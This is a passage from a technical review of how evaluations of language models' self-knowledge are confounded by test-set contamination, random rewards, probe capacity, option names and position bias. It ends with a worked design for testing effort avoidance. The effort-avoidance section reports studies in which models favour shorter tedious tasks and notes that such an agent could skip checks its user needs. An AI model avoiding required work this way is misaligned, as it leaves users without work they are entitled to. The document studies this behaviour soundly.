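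Leaked test items can't explain gains on problems a program has just generated. But the large gains first appeared when the training text became more focused on tasks, so earlier practice with the same kind of problem may well have made those gains possible.

The average effect of random rewards also varied widely across 12 saved versions from that later stage, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. If only half the runs show a large gain, an experimenter who does one run has an even chance of missing it. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed.

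In a further test, Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same two sets of stored answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average from one set and 4.5 from the other, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6. Both versions had the same number of randomly rewarded wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain the difference between them.

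Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer in a set format. Training on these prompts raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Since the training questions contained no mathematics, the result supports the idea that random rewards can strengthen a general habit, such as working in steps or finishing in the right format.

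Mao and colleagues also prove a property that makes random outcomes useful as a control. If each reward is independent of the question, the answer and everything earlier in training, then replacing the answer key with any other key leaves the range of possible training runs unchanged. This holds only if the experimenter doesn't use the key to decide when to stop or which run to keep. Reporting the best run breaks that condition, so the average is the safer figure. One of the later version's runs on stored answers reached 80.0%, although the average gain in that group was 4.5 points.

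*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and forms of clipping. The studies do establish that some Qwen models remember much of MATH-500 and that random rewards can also raise scores on new problems, but these findings are narrower than either side's original claim. It is still unknown how much of the 21.4-point gain came from memory. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including such rewards as a control and testing several families of models.

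### How exposure changes the difficulty curve

Leaked problems can raise a model's score and weaken the relation between difficulty and success. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems correctly whether it saw the whole problem or only the first 80%, 60% or 40%, even though removing most of a problem should make it much harder. On AIME 2025, the model solved five problems when it saw them whole, one when it saw the first 80%, and none when it saw less.

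Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They put copies of the MATH test set in the training text of small models (34 million to 344 million parameters), and with enough copies the scores came close to 100%. Accuracy fell to almost zero when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized the solutions.

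The researchers then grouped the problems by solution length, which ranged from 15 to 1,949 tokens. Longer solutions usually take more work, though length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Heavily contaminated models were almost equally accurate at all lengths when they always chose the most probable next token, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer solutions when they chose tokens with some randomness.

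If a model reproduces each token of a memorised solution correctly with probability p, it reproduces a whole solution of L tokens with probability pᴸ. At p = 0.999, that is 90% for 100 tokens but only 14% for 1,949. A model that always picks the most probable token makes no random errors, so it reproduces long solutions as reliably as short ones, as long as the memorised token is always the most probable. The sampling method can therefore hide or reveal a difficulty curve.

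These small models could solve almost nothing without the copies, so the experiment doesn't show how memory and real ability combine in a capable model. As a rough guide, suppose a model can recite a share m of the problems at every level of difficulty, and solves the rest with probability s:

success rate = m + (1 − m) × s

The model from the first section gets 90% of school sums and 30% of olympiad problems right, and it states those figures as its confidence. If half of each family leaks into the training data, its success rates rise to 95% and 65%, and the gap between the families shrinks from 60 points to 30. If its stated confidence stays the same, its AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.73 and it becomes badly underconfident on olympiad problems. An evaluator might conclude that the model had lost self-knowledge, when only its success rates had changed.

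Exposure can steepen the curve as well as flatten it. If only the school sums leaked, the gap would grow to 65 points. This is realistic, since near-copies in training data were more common for easier Codeforces problems.

Differences in difficulty can also hide a model's exposure to test items. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* with a much older model, Llama-2 7B. They wrote 1,000 additions, with 5 to 14 digits in total, in seven wordings. Before further training, the model did best on "Find the sum of" and worst on "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values", and the number of digits affected its performance even more than the wording. They then trained it on 700 of the additions, each in one wording, and tested it on those 700 and the 300 it hadn't seen, in all seven wordings.

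For additions with 5, 6, 7 or 11 digits, the model did better on unseen additions in some wordings than on familiar ones in other wordings. An evaluator who compared an awkwardly worded leaked item with a plainly worded new one could therefore miss the contamination.

The form of the exposure also mattered. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues trained one model on each addition problem in four different wordings, and another on each problem in a single wording repeated four times. On three wordings that neither model had seen in training, the four-wording model averaged 61.4% and the single-wording model averaged 71.0%. Counting how often an item appears in the training data is therefore not enough to predict how much easier it has become. An evaluator has to measure the model's success on new items at each level of difficulty, using the same wording and sampling settings as the main test.

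## Random and arbitrary labels

Random rewards make a model's training feedback independent of its answers. Experimenters can apply the same idea to labels. They can train a probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. They can also give a model a task with meaningless labels, so that what it learned about the subject in training no longer helps.

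### One random tag per word

A probe may predict difficulty well because the model's activations represent it, or because the probe has learned from hundreds of rated problems which words go with which ratings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the same ambiguity in probes for parts of speech. These probes could identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, but it was unclear whether ELMo represented them or the probes had learned the task themselves.

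Their control task keeps the words and the activations and replaces the tags. For each word in the vocabulary they draw one of 45 tags at random, favouring the common ones, and give that tag to every occurrence of the word. "The" might become a plural noun wherever it appears. Grammar can't predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

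A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not improve selectivity.

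Ranking a model's layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Each word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises words.

### Two objections to selectivity

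Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between extracting a property and learning the task. A model computes its activations from the sentence, and two different sentences almost never produce the same activations, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. On this view, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex it is.

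They also object to the control task itself. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so a lookup table can solve the task. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Their alternative is to remove something specific from the activations and measure the loss:

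gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here I is the information one quantity gives about another, T is the tag, R is the activation, and c(R) is what remains of the activation after c is applied, in their case only the word's identity. For parts of speech, the activations of multilingual BERT gave higher estimates than ordinary word vectors in only five of 11 languages.

This is the same kind of comparison as the word-frequency baseline for difficulty probes. It is often more useful than a random tag for studying the confound, because it measures what activations add to a cue the experimenter has named. Selectivity is still useful despite the argument from information, because an evaluator wants to know whether difficulty is present in a form the model could easily use. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a real question but leave it open.

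Running the same control task on an untrained model reveals a different problem. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity, it shouldn't depend much on the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains vectors placed before the input and uses GPT-2 itself to predict the tag. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

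| Method | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy on the random tags fell by 13 to 67 points when the model's weights were random, probably because training makes it easier to tell which word an activation belongs to. The two ways of judging a probe also give conflicting results. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, but on the untrained model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and a difference between two models or layers can come from either.

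### Shuffling labels at the same position

The main worry with a probe that predicts success is usually that it only recognizes a group of items with an unusually high or low success rate. A control for that shortcut should leave each group's success rate unchanged. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built such a control for positions in a model's written reasoning.

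They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They then asked each question again, requesting only the answer, and replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with one from the written reasoning. They labelled that activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds on new questions with a mean AUC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

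Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only how far along the model was. One control gives each position a single random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels at each position among the questions. If 30% of the activations at the 20th token were labeled as recovering the answer before the shuffle, 30% still are afterward, but which ones is random. A new probe trained and tested on the shuffled labels can score above 0.5 only by predicting how often activations at each position recover the answer.

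| Control | AUC on control labels, Llama | Selectivity, Llama | AUC on control labels, Qwen | Selectivity, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The shuffle gives the better estimate of how much position could have helped, because it keeps position as useful as it is in the real data, while a single random label makes it matter far more. Selectivity against the shuffle was positive for every task in both models, though only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causes.

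Much of a probe's score could still come from the difficulty of the questions. Suppose activations recover the answer 60% of the time on an easy question and 5% on a hard one. A probe that detected easy questions would do well on the real labels. The shuffle moves labels from one question to another, so the control probe can't use difficulty, and selectivity counts the whole resulting advantage as signal. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed the control for position, so this isn't an error, but a study of self-knowledge would need both their control and one that shuffles labels among the activations of a single question. The second control keeps each question's success rate but breaks the link between labels and position.

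### Shuffling success within a topic or source

The same idea applies to difficulty. In the first section's example of 200 school sums and olympiad problems, the model answered 90 of the sums and 30 of the olympiad problems correctly. A probe that has learned only to tell the two families apart would predict success on these problems with an AUC of 0.81.

If the experimenter shuffles all 200 outcomes together, a control probe trained on them has nothing to learn, and its expected AUC is 0.5. The real probe's selectivity is then 0.31, which looks like a strong signal. If the experimenter instead shuffles the outcomes within each family, 90 sums and 30 olympiad problems still count as successes. The control probe can still learn the families and also scores about 0.81, so selectivity falls to about zero, as it should.

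However, shuffling within groups narrows the range of possible selectivity values. In this example, even a perfect probe would have a selectivity of only 0.19. Only 31% of the success–failure pairs come from the same family, so a probe that ranked a success above a failure 70% of the time within each family, and left the order between families unchanged, would gain just 0.06. The AUC within each family is easier to interpret and should appear beside the selectivity.

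For the competition problems, the experimenter could shuffle the published solve rates among problems from the same competition with similar problem numbers. The control probe could then still use memorised problem numbers to predict difficulty, since the problems run roughly from easy to hard. Grouping by bands of about five numbers would be more practical than matching exact numbers, which would leave only a handful of the 500 problems in each group.

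Narrow groups also discard real self-knowledge. If a model can tell that it is weak at geometry, shuffling labels within topics gives the control probe that information too, so selectivity no longer includes it. Wide groups can inflate selectivity, because a cue such as prompt length can still vary within them. It is worth running the control with several groupings and reporting how much selectivity each one removes.

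No grouping can show where the difficulty information came from. One model may have memorised a problem's published solve rate, while another has never seen the rate but detects that the problem splits into many cases. A probe might predict difficulty equally well from both models, and random labels would be equally hard to learn from both. Measuring information doesn't help either, by Pimentel and colleagues' argument, because the text of a known problem identifies it and so in principle determines its published solve rate, whether or not the model has memorised that rate. To trace the source, an experimenter has to change what the model saw in training, or test it on problems that had no published ratings when it was trained.

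### Labels computed from the model's own activations

Random labels can also remove the meaning from a task that the model performs itself. Singh and colleagues applied random labels to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). That experiment was modeled on biofeedback, in which people see readings of their own heart rate or brain activity and learn to control them.

The sentences in that experiment describe everyday acts, some of them wrong, such as a mother telling her crying baby that she hates her. Ji-An and colleagues trained a classifier to separate right from wrong using a Llama model's activations, then used those activations to score each new sentence. They split the scores into two bins, gave the model up to 499 sentences with their bins, and had it predict the bin of another. They took good predictions as evidence that the model can monitor its activations. But the bins largely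 follow whether the act is wrong, which a model can infer from the sentences.

Singh and colleagues shuffled the "right" and "wrong" labels on 900 sentences before training the classifier. The classifier still found a direction in the activations that assigned every new sentence to a bin, but the bins no longer had anything to do with morality. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B predicted the bins far better than chance when the classifier was trained on the original labels. With the shuffled labels, they did about as well as always guessing the more common bin.

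Another version of the experiment had no labels to shuffle, because its bins came from the directions along which the activations vary most. Since relabelling was impossible, the researchers instead trained classifiers on the word vectors that enter the model's first layer. With the same number of examples, these input-only classifiers predicted the bins about as well as the models did.

They did the same with an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). In that experiment, the prompt contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give, for instance by placing a man's workplace in London when the model's own answer is Paris. The researchers measured how often each of the two answers could be read from the model's activations and divided the results into three levels. The model then predicted the level for new questions. The table shows accuracy on a test set where chance is 0.33.

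| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, own answer | Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B, own answer | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Classifier given the subject and the prompt's answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given both answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The classifiers match or beat the model in every case, although they are given only two names from each question. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers use how common the names are. The comparison is uneven, because the classifiers were trained on 450 questions and the model was given 30 examples. The classifiers' results show that the levels can be predicted from the input, but not that the model predicted them that way. The model's accuracies of 0.39 to 0.47 also leave little success to explain.

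### Whether the relabelled task can be learned

The drop after relabelling may instead occur because an arbitrary rule is harder to learn from examples than a familiar one. Singh and colleagues argue that the relabelled task could in principle be solved perfectly, since the bins still depend on a definite direction in the activations. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a learner still has to find that direction from the examples.

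Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token. Suppose the activations varied equally in all d = 4,096 directions, and a simple classifier could read them directly. If it averaged n labelled examples to estimate the right direction, its expected accuracy would be

accuracy = 1 − arccos(√(a / (a + d))) / π, where a = 2n / π

With 499 examples this gives 59%, and with 10,000 it gives 78%. A model with full access to its activations could therefore score close to chance because it had seen too few examples. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make learning easier, but a direction fitted to shuffled labels may not be one that is easy to learn. The calculation shows that having too few examples could explain much of the drop, but not how much it actually explains.

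A positive control can show whether a drop in accuracy under arbitrary labels reflects a failure of introspection. The experimenter trains a linear classifier on the model's activations, using the same relabelled examples that the model sees in its prompt. If the classifier reaches 80% accuracy and the model stays at 50%, the rule was learnable from that many examples, and the model failed to use information it had. If the classifier also stays near 50%, the test could not have detected introspection, and the drop is not evidence about it. The experimenter can also print each sentence's numerical score beside it and check whether the model finds the cut-off. If it doesn't, the problem is in learning arbitrary bins from a prompt.

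Another control is to explain the task in the prompt and randomize what happens inside the model. In experiments by Jack Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic, a researcher adds a pattern for some concept to the model's activations on randomly chosen trials, and the model reports whether it detects an injected thought. The prompt is the same on every trial, so its wording can't reveal the answer. In Singh and colleagues' version, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B did better than chance. But they also reported injected thoughts when the activations were untouched and the prompt only contained an emphatic claim that they were obsessed with, say, sushi. When given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts.

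A study of confidence could use this design by adding noise to the model's activations on randomly chosen trials, so that the model fails more often on the same questions. Because the trials are random, training-data knowledge of a question's difficulty can't predict which ones are impaired. If confidence fell on those trials, the cause would have to be the model's processing, although the model might be reacting to a general abnormality rather than to its lower chance of success.

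### Names that override definitions

Relabelling made the rule itself arbitrary. Giving the options arbitrary names but stating the rule in full is a much milder change, and it can even help. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) studied small models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a written definition, such as a sentence about invoices and refunds. The table gives the accuracy of one version of the open model LAYA on three public classification tasks.

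| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual names with definitions | 0.849 |
| Usual names without definitions | 0.856 |
| A, B and so on, with definitions | 0.797 |
| A, B and so on, without definitions | 0.569 |
| Each definition under another option's name | 0.136 |

The model can use the definitions when it has nothing else, but it largely ignores them when a meaningful name is present. In the last row, it mostly gives the wrong answer that the name suggests.

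On those tasks the usual names point to the right answer, so Azizi and colleagues also wrote PolicyBench, a set of invented support tickets where only the definitions state the rule. With options named "escalate" and "hold", the same version of LAYA scored 0.742. With "A" and "B" it scored 0.893, a gain of 0.151. Another neutral pair, "alpha" and "beta", gave 0.854. Among ordinary language models that scored the option names, Mistral-7B gained 0.153 from the letters and Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.120. Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy, but with the letters it chose the same option on 98.6% of tickets, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of names.

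The exception was VON, a model whose accuracy was exactly the same whatever the options were called. Its software passes only the definitions to the model and uses the names to report the answer. When the researchers changed LAYA's software to do the same, the effect disappeared. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy under mismatched names fell from 0.851 to 0.228. They did not change either model's weights, so this is good evidence that the names in the input caused the effect.

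A study of delegation would use names similar to "escalate" and "hold". If an experimenter offers a model "the hard task" or "the easy task" and explains the rewards for each, the model may respond to what it has learned about the words "hard" and "easy" and largely ignore the explanation. Neutral names, reassigned at random on each trial, remove that influence. A quick check is to ask the same question twice, changing only the names, and compare the probabilities. The model's confidence won't reveal the problem, because when names and definitions conflicted, the models Azizi and colleagues tested tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

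### Choices that average to one half

Experimenters usually also swap the order of the options, so that a habit of choosing the first one can't favour either task on average. But the swap can make this habit look like indifference between the tasks. Suppose three models each choose between an easy and a hard task in 100 pairs, and see every pair in both orders.

| Choices in the two orders | Always takes the first option | Chooses at random | Has firm but mixed preferences |
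|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task both times | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Hard task both times | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| First option both times | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Second option both times | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Easy task, share of all choices | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The models may have produced the result in the last row for different reasons. The model that chooses at random may be indifferent to difficulty. The choices of the model that always takes the first option may not depend on the tasks at all, and the model with firm preferences may be choosing by a feature unrelated to the experimenter's measure of difficulty. An evaluator who reported only the last row would miss these differences and conclude that difficulty affects none of the models' choices.

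Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this in a study of values. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each and collected 40 answers to every dilemma, 20 in each order. A common index of how firmly a model chooses is

index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the share of answers favouring one particular side. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so P was exactly 0.5 and the index recorded no preference.

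Won and colleagues call a dilemma locked if the same letter wins in both orders. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on nine. In 20 random answers, each letter has a 41.2% chance of winning and there is a 17.6% chance of a tie, so the same letter wins in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412², or 0.34. Chance alone would therefore lock about six of the 18 dilemmas, and Sonnet's nine are too close to that to count as evidence of a fixed habit. Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas correlated with the index at −0.986, but they point out that this is mostly arithmetic, since a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the index.

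Locking also depended on how the model was accessed and whether reasoning was on. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas through a subscription client, 39% through the developer's interface, and 22% with reasoning on. Its index rose from 0.34 in the first condition to 0.66 in the second and was about the same in the third. Researchers running a delegation study through the subscription client could therefore report that a model ignores difficulty when it had mostly ignored the options.

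A model may repeatedly choose the same letter for reasons other than its position. In the first version of PolicyBench, swapping which letter went with the rule changed accuracy, which appeared to show a preference for one position. However, one option had a detailed definition, while the other said only that nothing above applied. When Azizi and colleagues made the two definitions equally specific, the difference disappeared for two of the LAYA versions, because those models had been choosing the more specific definition.

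Randomised difficulty tags also need item-by-item analysis. Suppose a "hard" tag lowers a model's confidence by 20 points on half the questions and raises it by 20 on the rest. The average effect is zero, even though the tag changes the model's confidence on every question. Mismatched names on PolicyBench did have opposite effects on two LAYA versions, raising one's accuracy by 0.094 and lowering the other's by 0.262.

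To detect such effects, the experimenter can ask each question several times under each tag. If the tag has no effect on any question, the model's confidence on a question will differ no more between the two tags than between repeats under the same tag. If it differs more between tags, the model is responding to the tag on at least some questions, even if its average confidence is the same under both.

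## A combined design, worked through on effort avoidance

People tend to choose the easier of two tasks when the reward is the same. If language models do the same, an agent that picks its own work may skip the tedious checks its user most needs. Training-data knowledge of task difficulty is a hard confound to avoid in tests of effort avoidance, because training text contains many complaints about tedious work.

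### Short and long versions of the same task

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two tasks of the same kind, one with twice as many items as the other. The model named its choice and then did that task. Three kinds of task were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. Three were creative: crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Most pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160, and each model made 900 choices.

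A metaphor takes more text than a Roman numeral, so the researchers compared the two kinds of task at equal output length. For each model and task they fitted the curve

P(chooses the shorter version) = σ(a + b × log₂ T)

T is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes, including any reasoning. The constants a and b are fitted to the choices, and σ converts the result into a probability. The gap is the average of the tedious curve minus the average of the creative curve, both taken over the model's usual range of lengths. A model that took the shorter version 80% of the time on tedious tasks and 55% on creative ones would have a gap of 0.25.

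Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. The gap tended to be larger for models that scored higher on a general capability index. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 (not statistically significant) among the nine that don't. Wang and colleagues conclude that models dislike tedium and not just length, because a dislike of length would affect both kinds of task. They also gave the models free time with a computer and web access. The more capable models made more tool calls, which doesn't fit a general aversion to work.

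The risk of error is another possible explanation. The tedious tasks have right and wrong answers, and the prompt told models not to show their working. A model that gets each item right 99% of the time has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 items and only a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160. A joke acronym can't be wrong in the same way, so a model that preferred tasks it could complete without a mistake would choose the shorter version mainly on tedious tasks. Scoring the lists would show how much the risk of error differs between the two lengths.

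Position effects may also explain part of the trend with capability. A model that always takes the first option shows no gap, and in the study's other experiments position effects were stronger in models that don't reason before answering.

The researchers call the aversion emergent because developers train models to do tedious work, not to avoid it. But a model could have learned it from human writing about chores. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test this without base models, which have had only the initial training on text. They also note that token counts may be a poor measure of effort, that models may have recognised the test, and that the study had no human results for comparison.

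### Reported motivation and choice

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 1 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In separate sessions, they showed the models 1,500 random pairs of these tasks and told them to choose one task from each pair and do it. They stopped each reply once the model had named its choice and given a reason, so the models never did the tasks they chose.

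On average, the chosen task's motivation rating was 11.9 points higher than the rejected task's. A ten-point lead in rating multiplied the odds of choosing a task by about 3.0 for GPT-4o but about 1.2 for Llama.

Much of this probably comes from what the models had learned about different kinds of task. The 15 categories in the dataset explained 68% of the variation in ratings, with repetitive tasks such as counting to a billion near the bottom. The ratings also correlated at 0.47 with people's judgements of how motivated a typical person would be. The models even reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do.

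Expected failure is also a confound. The set includes 169 tasks that require physical actions, so about a quarter of random pairs contain at least one. Models' confidence that they could complete a task correlated at 0.78 with their motivation to do it, so a model that passed over tasks it could not do would seem to be choosing by motivation.

In one condition, the researchers picked one task in each pair at random and added a statement that it was probably too difficult for the model and that there was no point in trying hard. The models chose that task only 12.5% of the time on average, and Llama chose it 0.7% of the time. Because the statement was assigned at random, what the models had learned about the tasks in training can't explain these low rates. But the statement combines a claim that the task is difficult with a claim that effort is pointless, and the second claim comes close to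 telling the model to choose the other task.

Only one comparison concerns effort during the session itself. After doing a task, the models rated their motivation to do a similar one. These ratings correlated at 0.71 with the ratings from before the task, while two sets of ratings from before the task correlated at 0.88 with each other. Doing the task may have changed the ratings somewhat, but the question was also different. Nahum and colleagues mention other limits, including the range of tasks and their use of a language model to grade the work.

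Neither study separates a task's reputation from the effort it requires in the session. In both, the prompt describes the two options before the model has tried either, and each choice comes at the start of a new conversation. The model can therefore judge the work ahead only from the description and what it learned in training.

### Learning which option is harder

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, who also know the reputation of many tasks. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, solved it with the demand selection task. In one version, participants repeatedly draw from either of two decks of numbered cards. Depending on the colour, they judge whether the number is odd or even, or whether it is above or below five. The rule changes on 90% of cards in one deck and 10% in the other. Switching rules is harder than repeating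 one, but nobody tells the participants that the decks differ.

Participants came to prefer the deck with fewer changes. The decks' appearance gave no hint of difficulty, so participants could only have learned the difference by doing the work. In further experiments, avoiding errors and saving time did not fully explain the preference. The preference also didn't depend on participants noticing how the decks differed.

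A language model can do the same task if its earlier attempts stay in the conversation. But the 2010 version is a poor choice because the model's training data may describe it, and alternating between two simple rules may take the model no extra effort.

### Potions with nonsense names

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the human design. Five models played a game in which they chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe, which was either two or four ingredients in the right order. After 12 practice trials, they had 144 free choices and learned each time whether the recipe had worked. The researchers ran each model 50 times and compared the results with those of 175 people.

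GPT-5 chose two-ingredient potions 93% of the time, compared with 61% for people. In one variant, the researchers replaced the game's main terms with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket". GPT-5 still chose the two-step goals 92% of the time, so its preference didn't depend on anything it had learned about potions.

However, the prompt still listed how many steps each goal needed, so GPT-5 could have chosen the smaller number without any experience of the work. The shorter recipes are also easier to find, since four ingredients can form 12 ordered pairs but 24 sequences of four. A player who never repeats a failed guess needs 6.5 attempts on average to find the right pair and 12.5 to find the right sequence of four. GPT-5 mostly kept making the same potion, and 87% of its attempts succeeded, so it may have stayed with the first recipe that worked.

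Success doesn't explain every model's choices. GPT-5.4, playing through a web browser, also chose two-ingredient potions 93% of the time, even though it almost never got a recipe right in the median run.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, almost the same rate as people, but its choices showed a strong position effect. The first potion on the list was its most frequent choice in all 50 runs, and only 7% of its attempts succeeded. In the prompt that Molinaro and colleagues print, four of the six potions need two ingredients, so random choice would select a two-ingredient potion 67% of the time.

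### A design that combines the controls

The following design is illustrative, and all its results are invented. As in the demand selection task, the model should learn which option is harder by trying both.

Each puzzle is a ring of 16 tiles. Every tile has a letter and a number, and one also has a star. The player starts on the first tile, moves the number of spaces shown on the current tile each turn, reverses direction after landing on a vowel, and stops at the star. The answer is the letter on the tile visited just before the star. An easy puzzle takes three moves and a hard one takes twelve.

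The experimenter writes a private program that searches for rings that take twelve moves. To make the easy version, the program swaps the starred tile with the one the player would have reached on the third move, then runs both rings to confirm how many moves each takes. The easy puzzle therefore has the same rules, tiles and length as the hard one. The experimenter also trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart from the text alone. If its AUC is above about 0.5, perhaps because the star is usually nearer the start in easy rings, the program needs adjusting.

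**Model difficulty.** The experimenter runs the model 20 times on each version of 100 rings, which gives 2,000 attempts per level. Suppose it solves 99% of the easy puzzles and 97% of the hard ones, and writes about four times as much on the hard ones. Both levels are easy for this model by success rate, and they differ mainly in the amount of work, as they should in a test of effort avoidance.

Each episode is a new conversation:

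1. The program makes up two nonsense names of equal length, such as "velmo" and "tarsu", and tosses a coin to decide which one stands for the easy puzzles.
2. The model reads the rules and solves four puzzles of each kind in random order, each under its name. The prompt says that the meaning of the names may change, and gives no feedback on the answers.
3. The prompt offers another puzzle but shows only the two names, in random order. The model chooses one and solves that puzzle.
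4. The program swaps the names. The model solves eight more practice puzzles and chooses again.

The model isn't shown either puzzle when it chooses, and nothing in its training data indicates which name goes with the harder one. If it still chooses the easy puzzles more often, it must be using something from its practice attempts. The puzzles also need to be matched in length, because otherwise the model could learn which name leads to longer prompts without picking up any difference in the work required.

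### Counting the choices

Suppose a model always chooses the name that comes first in the alphabet. The coin decides whether that name leads to the easy puzzle, so the model makes the easy choice half the time in expectation. In 100 episodes, it would usually make between 40 and 60 easy first choices. If the model keeps the same name after the swap, it makes exactly one easy choice per episode, so exactly half of its choices overall are easy.

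Now suppose another model makes 62 easy first choices in 100 independent episodes. A permutation test shows how surprising this is if the model's choices don't depend on which name is easy. In that case the model would have chosen the same names however the coins had landed. The experimenter therefore keeps the recorded choices, tosses a new coin for each episode to decide which name counts as easy, and counts the easy choices again. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of counts at least as far from 50 as the real one. Because each count is just the number of heads in 100 fair tosses, there is also an exact answer:

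p = 2 × Σₖ₌₆₂¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

C(100, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 100 tosses. The factor of two makes the test two-sided, so 38 easy choices would count as equally surprising.

The second choices add information about whether the model follows the work or the name.

| First choice | Choice after the swap | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 34 |
| Easy | Hard | 28 |
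| Hard | Easy | 24 |
| Hard | Hard | 14 |

In the 52 episodes with one easy and one hard choice, the model chose the same name twice. Reversing the coin leaves these episodes with one easy choice each, so they don't affect the test. The model chose the easy puzzle both times in 34 of the other 48 episodes and the hard one both times in 14, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. The experimenter should decide before the run which of the two tests is the main one.

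The unit of analysis has to be the episode, because models often repeat a choice within a conversation, as GPT-5 did with potions. Suppose an experimenter runs ten episodes with ten choices each, and the model repeats its first choice throughout each episode. If it starts with the easy puzzle in seven episodes, the total is 70 easy choices out of 100. Treating the 100 choices as independent gives a p-value below 0.0001, while using the ten episodes as the units gives 0.34.

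A hundred episodes are also few for detecting a weak preference. If a model's true rate of easy first choices is 60%, the test will give a p-value below 0.05 in slightly under half of 100-episode experiments and almost 80% of 200-episode experiments.

### Avoiding failure, length or work

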